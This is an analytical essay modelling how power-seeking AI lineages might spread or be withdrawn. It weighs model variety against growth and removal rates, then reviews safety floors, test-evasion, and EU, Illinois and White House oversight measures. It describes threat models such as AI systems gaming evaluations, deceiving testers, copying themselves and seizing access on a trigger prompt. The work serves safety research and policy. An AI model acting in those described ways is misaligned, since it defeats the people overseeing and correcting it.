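Lenders with loose standards kept growing until house prices fell. How long a power-seeking AI lineage can keep growing depends on how fast it spreads and how soon somebody withdraws it. A small model can compare the effects of spread and withdrawal with the hedging benefit of variety. All its numbers are illustrative.

### Five lineages against one

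Suppose each AI lineage has a 10% chance of being dangerously power-seeking, and nobody can tell in advance which ones are. Suppose also that a catastrophe happens as soon as power-seeking lineages hold more than half of all deployment. If everybody uses one shared system, the risk of catastrophe is 10%.

Now divide deployment equally among five lineages whose faults are independent. At least three must be power-seeking for a catastrophe to happen at the start, which has a probability of

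10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%

Variety cuts the starting risk to about a twelfth. But there is a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) that at least one of the five systems is power-seeking, and any such system may grow.

Let power-seeking lineages have a growth advantage of s. By the logistic rule, the log of the odds of their combined share rises by s each month. One such lineage starts at 20%, with odds of 1 to 4, and reaches half when the odds are even. This takes ln(4)/s months, or about 14 months if s is 0.1. Meanwhile, let c be the removal rate, the chance per month that somebody finds the lineage and withdraws it. The chance that it lasts t months is e^(−ct), so the chance that it reaches half is

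e^(−c × ln(4)/s) = 4^(−c/s)

If two lineages are power-seeking, they start at 40% and need only ln(1.5)/s, or about 4 months. The table assumes that anyone who finds one also finds the other, so both disappear together.

| Power-seeking lineages | Probability | Share at the start | Months to reach half (s = 0.1) | Chance of reaching half if c = s | Chance of reaching half if c = 3s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
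| None | 59% | 0% | – | – | – |
| One | 33% | 20% | 14 | 25% | 1.6% |
| Two | 7% | 40% | 4 | 67% | 30% |
| Three or more | 0.9% | 60% or more | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Multiplying each probability by the chance of reaching half and adding the results gives a total risk of about 14% if c = s, 3.5% if c = 3s, and 41% with no removal. Five lineages are as risky as one shared system when c is about 1.4 times s. So if s is 0.1 a month, variety lowers the risk only if inspectors find and withdraw a power-seeking lineage within about seven months on average.

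The source of the risk changes as removal gets faster. At c = s, most of the risk comes from a single power-seeking lineage that nobody stops during its 14 months of growth. At c = 3s, about 60% comes from cases with two such lineages, which are rarer but leave inspectors only four months to act.

In the model, power-seeking helps a lineage grow, which is the disputed part of the argument against variety. If it doesn't, the five-lineage risk stays at 0.9%. If we weight the two outcomes by their probability, five lineages with no removal are safer than one only if the chance that power-seeking helps growth is below 23%. With c = s, that threshold rises to about 70%.

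### More lineages

For larger numbers of lineages, the result is simplest when power-seeking is rare. Let each of n lineages have a small probability p of being power-seeking. Two at once is then very unlikely. The chance of having one is about np, and it must grow from a share of 1/n, with odds of 1 to n − 1. The total risk is roughly

n × p × (n − 1)^(−c/s)

The risk from one shared system is p, so variety helps if c/s is greater than ln(n)/ln(n − 1). That threshold is 1.58 for three lineages, 1.16 for five, 1.05 for ten and nearly 1 for fifty. In a market with many lineages, variety therefore helps roughly when c is greater than s, meaning removal is faster than spread. The table uses p = 0.1%.

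| Lineages | Risk if c = s/2 | Risk if c = 2s |
|---|---|---|
| One shared system | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.25% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.012% |
| 50 | 0.7% | 0.002% |

If removal is slower than spread, each additional lineage makes things worse. If removal is faster, each one helps, because a newcomer that starts small takes longer to reach half, which gives inspectors more time to find it.

This assumes that inspectors watch fifty lineages as closely as five. Suppose instead that they divide a fixed amount of effort equally among the lineages, and that this effort would give a removal rate of 15s if spent on a single lineage. The risk is then lowest with four lineages, at 0.065 times the risk with one shared system. It rises to 0.08 times with five, 0.4 times with ten and 2.2 times with twenty.

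### Changing the assumptions

The table shows how the five-lineage result changes when one assumption changes at a time. The shared system's risk stays at 10%.

| Change to the model | Risk if c = s | Risk if c = 3s | Variety helps if c is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 3.5% | 1.4s |
| Half of the risk is common to all five lineages | 12% | 6% | 1.3s |
| In one case in ten, nobody can withdraw the lineage | 17% | 7% | 1.9s |
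| The chance of removal is proportional to a lineage's share | 27% | 13% | 3.8s |
| Catastrophe requires 90% of deployment | 1.6% | 0.01% | 0.4s |
| Catastrophe requires only 20% of deployment | 41% | 41% | No value of c |

**Shared faults.** If the companies train on the same data or use the same safety tests, their lineages may all be power-seeking for the same reason. In the second row, there is a 5% chance that all five are power-seeking. The starting risk rises from 0.9% to 5.1%, so the hedging benefit roughly halves. But the extra risk from selection also shrinks, because the lineages differ less. The break-even rate therefore hardly changes, and the choice between one system and five matters less.

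A company can switch off its own chatbot, but nobody can recall downloaded weights. If one case in ten cannot be recalled, the total risk is still about 5% even if the others are removed instantly.

**Detection that depends on size.** Users and journalists probably notice a fault sooner in a widely used system. The fourth row therefore makes a lineage's removal rate proportional to its market share, with c as the rate for a lineage that holds the whole market. This makes it much harder to remove a lineage before it reaches half the market, because it is hardest to find when it is small. However small it starts, it reaches half with a probability of at least 2^(−c/s), and splitting the market into more lineages cannot push the probability below that.

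The model assumes that inspectors never catch a power-seeking shared system in time, because it holds the whole market from the start. But if a catastrophe took some months to develop after power-seeking lineages passed half the market, inspectors might still step in. If they were as likely to succeed with one system as with five, both risks would fall by the same factor and the break-even value of c would stay at 1.4s. If they instead caught half of the power-seeking shared systems but none of the power-seeking majorities in a varied market, the risk from a shared system would be 5% and the break-even value of c would rise to about 2.3s.

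A shared system that misbehaved might be easier to catch because every inspector would be studying the same system. It would also be harder to withdraw, since its users would have nothing to switch to. Some businesses already hedge against having no alternative. Ara Kharazian (2026), lead economist at the payments company Ramp, reports that 16% of businesses in Ramp's data pay for both OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 8% a year earlier.

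If inspectors find two power-seeking lineages separately, the total risk falls from 3.5% to 2.4% at c = 3s but doesn't change at c = s. Removing one lineage leaves the other with a smaller share, but inspectors still have to find it.

**Uneven growth.** Lo and Zhao show that random swings in the relative size of two lineages grow with the square root of time, whereas the effect of a steady advantage grows in proportion to time. If the advantage s averages 0.1 a month with a standard deviation of 0.2, luck matters more than the advantage for about the first four months. Luck also helps a power-seeking lineage, because a lucky run can carry it past half before anyone finds it. At c = 0.1, the chance of a single lineage reaching half rises from 25% to roughly 30%, and a lineage with no advantage would have a chance of roughly 4%.

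Everything above assumes that society can withstand a minority of bad systems. If harm were instead proportional to the share of deployment that power-seeking lineages held, variety would make the harm more predictable but wouldn't reduce its average. The expected share would be 10% with either one system or five, and any positive s would make the average harm rise over time.

### A market that converges on one winner

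Selection can remove the protection that variety gives even when it doesn't favour power-seeking. Suppose one of the five lineages grows faster than the rest because it is cheaper, and price is unrelated to conduct. Once that lineage passes half of deployment, the risk is back to at least 10%, because it is as likely to be power-seeking as any other.

A market with one dominant lineage has the same problem from the start. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year*, ChatGPT's share of chatbot traffic fell from 77.6% to 53.7%. Similarweb, which collects the data, gives almost the same figures in *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026). Under the model's rule, if ChatGPT had been power-seeking, it could have caused a catastrophe alone at either date. The other chatbots would offer protection only once the largest share fell below half. Web visits measure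 deployment only roughly, because they leave out agents that work inside companies.

### How fast real lineages spread

The same traffic figures give some idea of realistic values of s. The growth advantage is the change in the log odds divided by the number of months.

| Lineage and measure | Change in share | Months | s per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, web traffic | 7.3% to 26.7% | 12 | 0.13 |
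| Claude, web traffic | 1.4% to nearly 8% | 12 | 0.15 |
| ChatGPT, web traffic | 77.6% to 53.7% | 12 | −0.09 |
| Grok, apps | 1.6% to 15.2% | 12 | 0.20 |
| Anthropic, US businesses that pay it | 14.3% to 43.8% | 10 | 0.15 |

The Grok figures come from Fortune (2026). The Decoder reports that Grok's share of web traffic stayed at around 3%, so the same lineage can look like an invader in one dataset and a stagnant product in another. The last row combines October 2025 figures from Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* with August 2026 figures from Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. It measures adoption, and a business can pay several companies, so Anthropic could have grown without rivals losing customers.

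Successful products therefore seem to have growth advantages of between 0.1 and 0.2 a month. At that rate, a lineage would go from a 20% share to 50% in 7 to 14 months. But these advantages come from everything that makes a product attractive, including price, quality and marketing, and none of the figures shows how much of the growth comes from power-seeking. If overreach accounted for a tenth of an advantage like Gemini's, s would be 0.013. Going from 20% to 50% would then take about nine years, and variety would help as long as inspectors found the fault within about four and a half years.

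The advantage also has to last. The research institute Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of AI capability. On that index, 17 models held the top position between February 2024 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. GPT-4 had led for 352 days. Epoch counts any rise in the estimated score as a change of leader, so some leads ended on differences too small to be meaningful. Epoch also found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones.

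If a lineage grows only because it is the most capable, its advantage may therefore disappear within months. With a monthly advantage of s = 0.1 for four months, one lineage would grow only from 20% to 27%. Two power-seeking lineages that together started at 40% would stop just short of half. A single lineage out of five reaches half only if s multiplied by the number of months it lasts is at least ln(4), or about 1.4. An advantage that lasted four months would have to be about 0.35 a month, well above anything in the table. A company that regains the lead with each new release can escape this limit, because its advantage belongs to the lineage and not to one model.

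### Generation times

Epoch's figure of seven weeks is how long a model leads. The release dates in the same data show how long a lineage takes to produce a successor. Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.8 in five steps between 22 May 2025 and 28 May 2026, an average of 74 days each. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 in four steps that averaged 65 days. Both averages are a little shorter than the three months to a year that Lo and Zhao assume for a cycle of training and deployment.

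Other kinds of lineage can reproduce much faster. No comparable dataset exists for fine-tuned models, prompts or agents that copy themselves, so the generation times in the last three rows below are guesses. Each row assumes that the power-seeking lineage grows 5% faster per generation, so it needs 28 generations to go from 20% to 50%.

| What reproduces | Time per generation | Time from 20% to 50% | Variety helps if removal takes less than |
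|---|---|---|---|
| Major model release | 74 days | 5.6 years | 3 years |
| Fine-tuned model | 1 week | 6 months | 15 weeks |
| Edited prompt | 1 day | 4 weeks | 15 days |
| Agent that copies itself | 1 hour | 28 hours | 15 hours |

The last two rows apply only where software does the copying without waiting for a person. A company may test a new prompt every day, but most of its customers will not reconsider their choice of product that often. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* describes the cost of switching between OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding models as minimal. Easy switching makes it easier to withdraw a system, because customers can leave it quickly, but it also raises s, because a power-seeking system can win customers quickly.

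Populations in Lo and Zhao's simulations needed 600 to 2,200 cycles to come close to their final mix. By the same conversion, that is 120 to 450 years at 74 days a cycle, or about 1.6 to 6 years at one day a cycle. An early look would be misleading at either speed, because the share of aligned behaviour averaged at least 87% over the first 50 cycles in all three simulated cases but ended at 48%, 20% and 38%.

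Each release can remove a bad trait from a company's lineage or introduce one. If s is 0.1 a month and companies release a new version every 74 days, the break-even removal rate gives a trait a 72% chance of surviving each release. If retraining removes overreach in more than 28% of releases, even by accident, variety helps without any inspectors. But each release may also make a safe lineage power-seeking. If the chance is 2% per release and a company makes five releases a year, one lineage has about a 10% chance of turning within a year, and five lineages have a 40% chance that at least one will. These figures are close to the ones the model started with, so its opening draw can be read as one year of releases.

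### How long detection and withdrawal take

Removal times vary even more than generation times. OpenAI began to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o after about three days, and within about three hours it stopped the training run in which an agent had reached a public chatbot. An average removal time of three days makes c about 10 a month, or 100 times s if s is 0.1. A power-seeking lineage would then have almost no chance of growing from a fifth of deployment to half.

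Both of these faults were easy to see, and the company controlled every copy. The lending boom shows what can happen when faults cause no visible loss for years. If it took five years on average to discover that an agent was quietly collecting access it didn't need, c would be 0.017 a month. At s = 0.1, a lineage with a fifth of the market would reach half the market 79% of the time. The risk with five lineages would be about 34%, more than three times the risk with a shared system.

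So the average removal time matters less than the removal time for hidden faults. Researchers could estimate it by looking back at serious faults found in released agents and recording when each faulty version came out. They would have to allow for faults that nobody has found yet, which probably take the longest to remove.

### When rivals learn faster than the market selects

Removing a lineage doesn't help if its rivals have already copied what it did. In an example from *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, the environment changes to favour behaviour that only one agent in 10,000 already has. Selection alone takes about 145 generations to cut the growth lost to unsuitable behaviour by 99%. If the other lineages also close 10% of their remaining gap to the favoured behaviour in each generation and pass on the improvement, this takes 22 generations. If each agent also generates one variant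 of itself per generation and keeps any progress, it takes 6.2.

Selection is slow here mainly because the favoured type is rare at first, whereas learning can improve every lineage at once. The paper also proves that learning is faster in the long run if lineages close more than a fraction 1 − e^(−Δ) of the gap in each generation, where Δ is the favoured lineage's growth advantage per generation. In the example Δ is 0.081, so the threshold is about 8%.

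Suppose the market rewards overreach. If competitors quickly copy successful agents' methods, most of the population will become power-seeking before any one lineage gains much share. The number of lineages then makes little difference, because the trait would spread even if no lineage had it at the start. Competition among lineages is the main way the trait spreads only when companies learn slowly from customers and from each other, or when their testers reject overreach.

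Trying more variants within a company speeds up adaptation, but with diminishing returns. In the same example, an agent that generates ten variants per generation needs 3.9 generations, while one that generates a single variant needs 6.2. If variety speeds up adaptation in this way, the first few variants matter far more than the hundredth.

Variety also gives a different kind of protection when learning is aimed at the wrong target. Suppose the environment most rewards agents that complete their task in 60% of the cases where the task conflicts with a rule, but a flawed test trains them towards 55%. If all agents belonged to one lineage, they would stay at 55% for as long as the test was in use. A second lineage that had kept to 60% would grow faster and eventually replace the one with the flawed test. But its advantage would be only 0.5% per generation, so its share would take about 270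 generations to grow from 20% to 50%, or 55 years at the pace of major releases. If the test trained agents towards 40% instead, the advantage would be 8%, and the same growth would take about three and a half years. Selection corrects large errors much faster than small ones, and it corrects either only if the real environment rewards the right behaviour.

Treating selection as a race between spread and removal also assumes that lineages keep their traits while they compete. If each generation differs from the last as much as Harris expects of self-designing systems, perhaps no lineage will keep a 5% advantage for the 28 generations it needs to grow from a 20% share to 50%.

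### When catastrophe comes too soon for selection to matter

Selection takes time, and an event might trigger every power-seeking system at once before selection has had much effect. For example, an attacker might publish a prompt that makes them all seize whatever access they can. Suppose such a trigger has probability k each month. It causes a catastrophe if power-seeking lineages hold more than half of deployment. Otherwise their attempt fails and exposes them, and their owners withdraw them.

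In a varied market, an early trigger therefore works like a removal. A single power-seeking lineage must grow from 20% to 50% before anyone finds it and before the trigger comes, and the probability of that is

4^(−(c + k)/s)

If s is 0.1 and c is 0.05, removal alone is far too slow for variety to help. If triggers also come once every five months on average, k is 0.2. Some power-seeking majorities will be found before their trigger comes, which multiplies the risk by k/(k + c), or 0.8, whether there is one system or five. The risk is then 8% for a shared system and 3.6% for five lineages. Selection overtakes the protection that variety gives when c + k is less than about 1.4s for five lineages, or less than about s for a large number of them.

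If k is much larger than s, selection hardly matters, and the choice between one system and five depends mainly on the opening comparison of 10% with 0.9%. This might be true of a flaw that attackers can exploit in any AI model as soon as it is released. Such a flaw would be a strong reason to want variety if the systems' flaws were independent.

The conclusion reverses if a minority can cause a catastrophe. If a lineage with a fifth of deployment could cause one, the five-lineage risk would be 41% from the first day, and no removal rate would help. Selection would play no part in that risk, because a bad lineage would not have to spread. Each added lineage would raise the risk by adding another chance of a bad one, until each lineage's share fell below the threshold.

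That threshold probably depends on what the systems can reach. An agent that writes advertisements may need most of the market to do lasting damage, while one that operates payment systems may need only a few installations. The threshold may also fall as agents become more capable. If so, variety might protect people at first and later stop protecting them, even if s, c and the number of lineages stay the same.

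## Safety floors that remove dangerous variants and keep the rest

A safety floor is a minimum standard that every lineage must meet before anyone trains, releases or keeps running it. In the five-lineage model, where each lineage has a 10% chance of being power-seeking, a floor would lower that chance directly. Lineages that pass can still differ in every other way, including method, price and skill. Animal breeders use a similar rule, called truncation selection, when they breed from every animal above a cut-off and none below it.

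### What a cut-off does to the average

In the original example, lineages A, B and C had power-seeking scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8, and C grew fastest. Suppose a regulator bars every lineage with a score above 0.5. C leaves the market, and its customers divide between A and B in proportion to their shares, so A has two thirds of the population and B one third. The mean score drops at once from 0.230 to 0.167.

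Selection between A and B continues, but the mean score rises by only 0.004 in the next generation, compared with 0.028 when C was present. Most of the difference comes from the score variance, which falls from 0.044 to 0.009. The slope falls much less, from 0.69 to 0.5, because B still outgrows A. Eventually, B would take over and the mean would approach 0.3 instead of 0.8.

A floor therefore limits how far selection for power-seeking can go but doesn't reverse it. If developers could build agents with any score, and a higher score always brought faster growth, the population would end up just under the cut-off. Similarly, the lenders that still had to obey state laws after 2004 competed on loan features the laws didn't cover.

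The cut-off also slows the rise in mean fitness from 0.02 to 0.002 per generation, because it removes C, the product that customers took up fastest. This loss disappears if C's developer can retrain the agent to meet the standard without making it less useful. If the retrained C scores 0.1 and still grows by half each generation, the mean score barely moves for two generations and then falls towards 0.1.

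Suppose a floor cuts each lineage's chance of being power-seeking from 10% to 2% in the five-lineage model. A test that caught four out of five dangerous lineages would do this if developers replaced the failures with safe ones. The chance that at least one of the five is power-seeking would fall from 41% to 10%, and the risk in a world with one shared system would fall from 10% to 2%. The floor makes both arrangements much safer but hardly changes the choice between them, because the removal rate at which variety starts to help falls only from about 1.4 to 1.2 times the growth advantage s.

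### Variants that appear after the test

A test only gives evidence about a lineage at the time inspectors run it. Suppose each new release has a 2% chance of turning a safe lineage power-seeking. A lineage that passed with a 2% chance of being power-seeking is back to about 10% after four more releases, which takes less than ten months at the recent pace of major models. If inspectors test every release and catch 80% of power-seeking versions each time, the chance after each passed test settles at about 0.5%. This assumes that a power-seeking lineage that passes one test still has an 80% chance of failing the next.

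Some agents have no separate releases to test, because they change their own memory, tools or weights while they work. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* that security research usually assumes an agent stays the same between deployments. If an attacker corrupts an agent that stays the same, restarting it undoes the damage, but an agent that stores what it learns may carry the corruption into every later session. Inspectors would have to retest such an agent after each substantial change to what it stores, or monitor its ordinary work.

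Customers can also change an agent after it has passed, for instance by deleting a limit from its prompt. A floor that applies only to the underlying model would miss this.

### Dangerous variants that the test misses

Suppose a test misses 10% of dangerous variants. If developers submit twenty dangerous variants, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Müller and colleagues expect tests of outward behaviour to miss rare catastrophic failures, and they say a trade-off between usefulness and controllability makes the risk worse. If they are right, the variants closest to the safety floor will often be the ones developers most want to release.

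Adding tests can catch more of the dangerous variants. If a second test has the same error rate as the first and its misses are unrelated, 1% of dangerous variants pass both, and the chance that at least one of twenty passes falls to 18%. A third such test lowers it to 2%. But if the second test misses half of the variants that the first one missed, the chance with two tests is still 64%. Extra tests also fail some safe lineages. If each of three tests independently fails 5% of them, the floor removes 14% of the safe lineages, along with some of the variety it should preserve.

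Retakes create the same problem. A dangerous agent with an independent 10% chance of passing each attempt has an 88% chance of passing at least once in twenty. A developer could retake a test many times in good faith, making small repairs after each failure. Inspectors would have to count the attempts and treat a pass after many failures as weak evidence of safety.

### Selection for passing the test

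Repeating the same test removes the dangerous variants it detects and leaves the ones it misses. Their descendants may inherit whatever hid them, as happened with digital organisms that evolved to copy slowly only when a researcher was testing them.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 variants are dangerous and the test misses ten. After the first round, 910 variants remain, of which 1.1% are dangerous. If the ten pass on their ability to evade the test and grow 5% faster per generation than the others, they make up half the population after about 92 generations, however often inspectors repeat the test. An unrelated second test would stop their share from growing if it caught 5% of them in each generation. Lineages would probably adapt to that test too, so inspectors would need a supply of new ones.

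Müller and colleagues propose keeping evolving systems in an isolated sandbox until people have tested and understood them, according to The NESS's *Evolving AI* (2026), a blog post about their paper. The NESS doubts that this is enough, because a system prone to deception might trick its users into thinking it was safe until they released it.

Harris's answer to selection for agents that deceive evaluators was to allocate computing power by objective criteria. A safety floor could apply this idea by using an automatic record of the access an agent used during ordinary work. Somebody other than the agent's owner should keep the record where the agent can't tamper with it.

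### Developers outside the floor

Meeting a standard usually means spending time on testing, losing the sales a barred variant would have brought in, or something similar. Developers who are exempt can therefore grow faster. If the standard lowers growth by 0.03 a month and exempt developers start with 5% of the market, they reach half of it in about eight years. If it lowers growth by 0.1 a month, they take two and a half years. The 2004 exemption for national banks shows that rivals still bound by the rules may also take more risk.

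Regulators could close part of this gap with a rule that applies to training above a certain amount of computation. Training a leading model takes many chips, which are hard to hide, so the rule would reach large developers whether or not they had agreed to it. But it would miss many of the variants that people make from existing models, because editing a prompt takes almost no computation and removing a model's refusals takes very little.

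A lineage with a large market share needs a lot of computing power to run, whoever made it. If data centres refused to run agents that hadn't passed the safety tests, the floor would cover edited models too, apart from those on private computers. A country could get a similar effect within its borders by keeping untested systems off the market.

Applying the floor to every company may leave fewer lineages, since a test costs a small company about as much as a large one. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, has warned against companies using safety concerns to lobby for rules that shield them from competition, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Suppose that testing costs drove out two of the model's five lineages, and that each of the remaining three had a 2% chance of being power-seeking. The chance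 of a power-seeking majority at the start would be 0.12%, about fifteen times as high as with five tested lineages but well below the 0.9% for five untested ones.

### One blind spot for every lineage

Developers whose models fail a test will change them until they pass. If all developers use the same test, their models may all keep the faults it misses, which would make variety a weaker hedge. Nobody appears to have measured how large this effect is for AI.

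The table shows what could happen with five lineages. The last column assumes that half of each lineage's remaining 2% risk comes from a fault that the test misses in all five. As before, c is the removal rate and s is the growth advantage.

| | No floor | Floor, unrelated faults | Floor, half of the remaining risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A given lineage is power-seeking | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| At least one of five is | 41% | 10% | 6% |
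| At least three of five are at the start | 0.9% | 0.008% | 1.0% |
| Total risk of catastrophe if c = s | 14% | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| Total risk of catastrophe if c = 3s | 3.5% | 0.3% | 1.1% |

A safety floor with a shared blind spot makes each lineage five times safer, but it slightly raises the chance of a power-seeking majority at the start. That increase matters little if removal is slow, because most of the risk then comes from a single bad lineage that has time to grow. If removal is fast, the shared blind spot accounts for most of the remaining risk. The floor lowers the total risk in both cases, but it would not help if an early trigger made all power-seeking systems act at once, before selection or removal had any effect.

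Regulators could reduce the problem by setting the result each lineage must achieve and letting developers choose the method. Inspectors could also draw each lineage's tests at random from a large pool, so that no two lineages faced quite the same set. But random selection would make scores harder to compare, and a developer whose model failed could complain that a rival got easier tests.

### Controlling how systems reproduce

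A regulator can also limit copying. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, propose controlling replication, treating model variants as genetic material and changing selection pressures so that deception brings no advantage. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, a person would have to approve an AI system's deployment and any attempt by the system to host itself. Reviewers would trace the origin of adapters (small sets of added weights that change a model's behaviour) and of merges, which combine the weights of several models. The proposals also include routine tests for deception, licences, staged releases and audits.

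Requiring a person's approval slows a lineage even if that person almost always says yes. If people approved new copies once a week, the agent that copies itself every hour would take about six months to go from a fifth of the population to half, instead of 28 hours. That gives inspectors far more time to find a fault.

The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research calls for absolute control over the reproduction of AI systems, but this can't be achieved for models whose weights are already on private computers. Partial control may still be worth having, because a barrier that stops nine escapes out of ten leaves far fewer to deal with. Doctors likewise prescribe antibiotics even though bacteria evolve resistance to them. But the comparison with antibiotics suggests that a barrier will work best when it is new, so its early record may make it look more effective than it will be later.

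Rana and Singh want regulators to decide which systems need such controls by carrying out an "evolvability risk assessment", which would check five properties:

- whether the system can copy itself or start new instances on its own;
- whether its prompts, memories, tools, code or policies persist in later versions;
- whether it has a source of variation, such as rewriting, fine-tuning or merging;
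- whether rewards, benchmarks, user engagement, market success or evasion create selection;
- whether it has access to browsers, cloud computing, robots or an institution's workflows.

They cite Continual Harness as a sign that this is urgent. In this system, an agent can improve its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run.

Developers of high-impact agents would also keep lineage records covering prompts, memories, tools, adapters, merges and reward models. They could release an agent only if it met fixed conditions. It couldn't acquire cloud computing on its own or deploy itself without supervision, and it would run in a sandbox. Each variant would carry a signature and be revocable, and independent logs would record its high-risk actions. It would also have to pass prespecified shutdown tests in unfamiliar circumstances.

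Most of these conditions are either met or not, which makes them easier to check than power-seeking. But Rana and Singh don't say how many of the five properties should trigger controls, or how strong each must be. The cancellation agents in the gym example have three. Their prompts persist, clients edit the prompts, and subscriber retention determines which versions are kept. The agents can't copy themselves, and they have little access beyond customers' accounts. Obstinacy still spread because the vendor copied them. An assessment that triggered controls only when all five properties were present would have missed these agents.

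Lineage records would probably help most after someone finds a fault. They would show which other variants inherited it, and revocable signatures would let a developer stop all of them at once. This would raise the removal rate for systems on servers the developer controls.

### EU powers over general-purpose models

The European Union's rules are the closest current example of a safety floor that can remove a lineage. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. These powers cover general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task.

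The strictest duties apply to providers of models with systemic risk, meaning models that could cause widespread harm. Providers must test these models adversarially, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), publishing a model under an open licence doesn't exempt its provider from these duties. Models on the market before the obligations began in August 2025 have a transition period.

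The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Arab48 reports that more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, received the questions about safety and security. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* instead gives that number for separate requests about copyright and training data. If a provider's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself.

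*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and how they had changed their practices. It also describes an open letter urging EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market, which suggests that the Commission had not yet used those powers. The letter's supporters want the EU to verify what companies report about their computing power and test results, because the strictest duties depend on providers' own declarations. Without such checks, a developer could avoid those duties by understating its computing power. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that by early December the AI Office had set up a whistleblower tool and appointed a scientific adviser to support model testing.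 Whistleblowers could shorten the time it takes to find hidden faults, which matters most for the removal rate.

The EU bans some uses and kinds of AI outright. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists social scoring and manipulative techniques among the practices banned since February 2025. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* reports that since 2 December 2026 nobody may sell or use AI systems in the EU that generate sexual images of people without their consent. This newer ban is the simplest form of truncation, and inspectors can recognise the banned variant by what it produces. None of these bans targets agents that take access beyond their task.

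Many agents also fall under separate rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit and critical infrastructure. According to Legal 500, lawmakers have postponed these rules until 2 December 2027, or until August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. A system already in use by then generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly. This gives companies a reason to keep an old agent instead of replacing it with a safer one that would have to comply.

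### Audits in Illinois from 2028

Illinois enacted Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* says it applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and puts most duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028, these large developers must publish a safety framework and pay independent auditors to check every year that they follow it. They must also report certain incidents within 72 hours. One kind of incident is close to power-seeking: a model, outside a controlled test, deceives its developer to evade oversight in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

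The law had little practical force in December 2026. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, its first duties, including company disclosures and a ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, start on 1 January 2027.

The framework must set out how the developer defines its own risk thresholds, and the auditors check compliance with that framework. The law therefore sets a floor for procedure, and each company decides which models count as dangerous. This probably makes companies less likely to share a blind spot, but a company can choose a lenient threshold and still pass its audit.

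The penalties are also small. EIN Presswire's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* gives a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first fine would be at most 0.2% of that, so it would deter only violations that bring in very little money.

The Illinois law covers any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, including those based elsewhere, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. California and New York use the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which is ten times the EU's. Only a handful of models now exceed it, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Most of the uncensored models on Hugging Face would fall outside the main duties because their makers earn far less than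 $500 million a year.

### The White House accord

President Trump and six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee review the results. The controls are meant to prevent models from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems, so they address a central part of power-seeking more directly than the EU's general duties do.

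Baker Botts notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and doesn't appear to apply to the rest of the industry. An AI developer that didn't sign avoids the burden of complying, and a signatory that falls behind can stop complying without a legal penalty. In the five-lineage model, the accord might lower the chance that some of the largest lineages are power-seeking, but it can't bar any lineage.

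Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, at a meeting with officials on 3 December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. They also committed to having minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, so the accord had no common minimum yet. The White House said only that the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by that January date.
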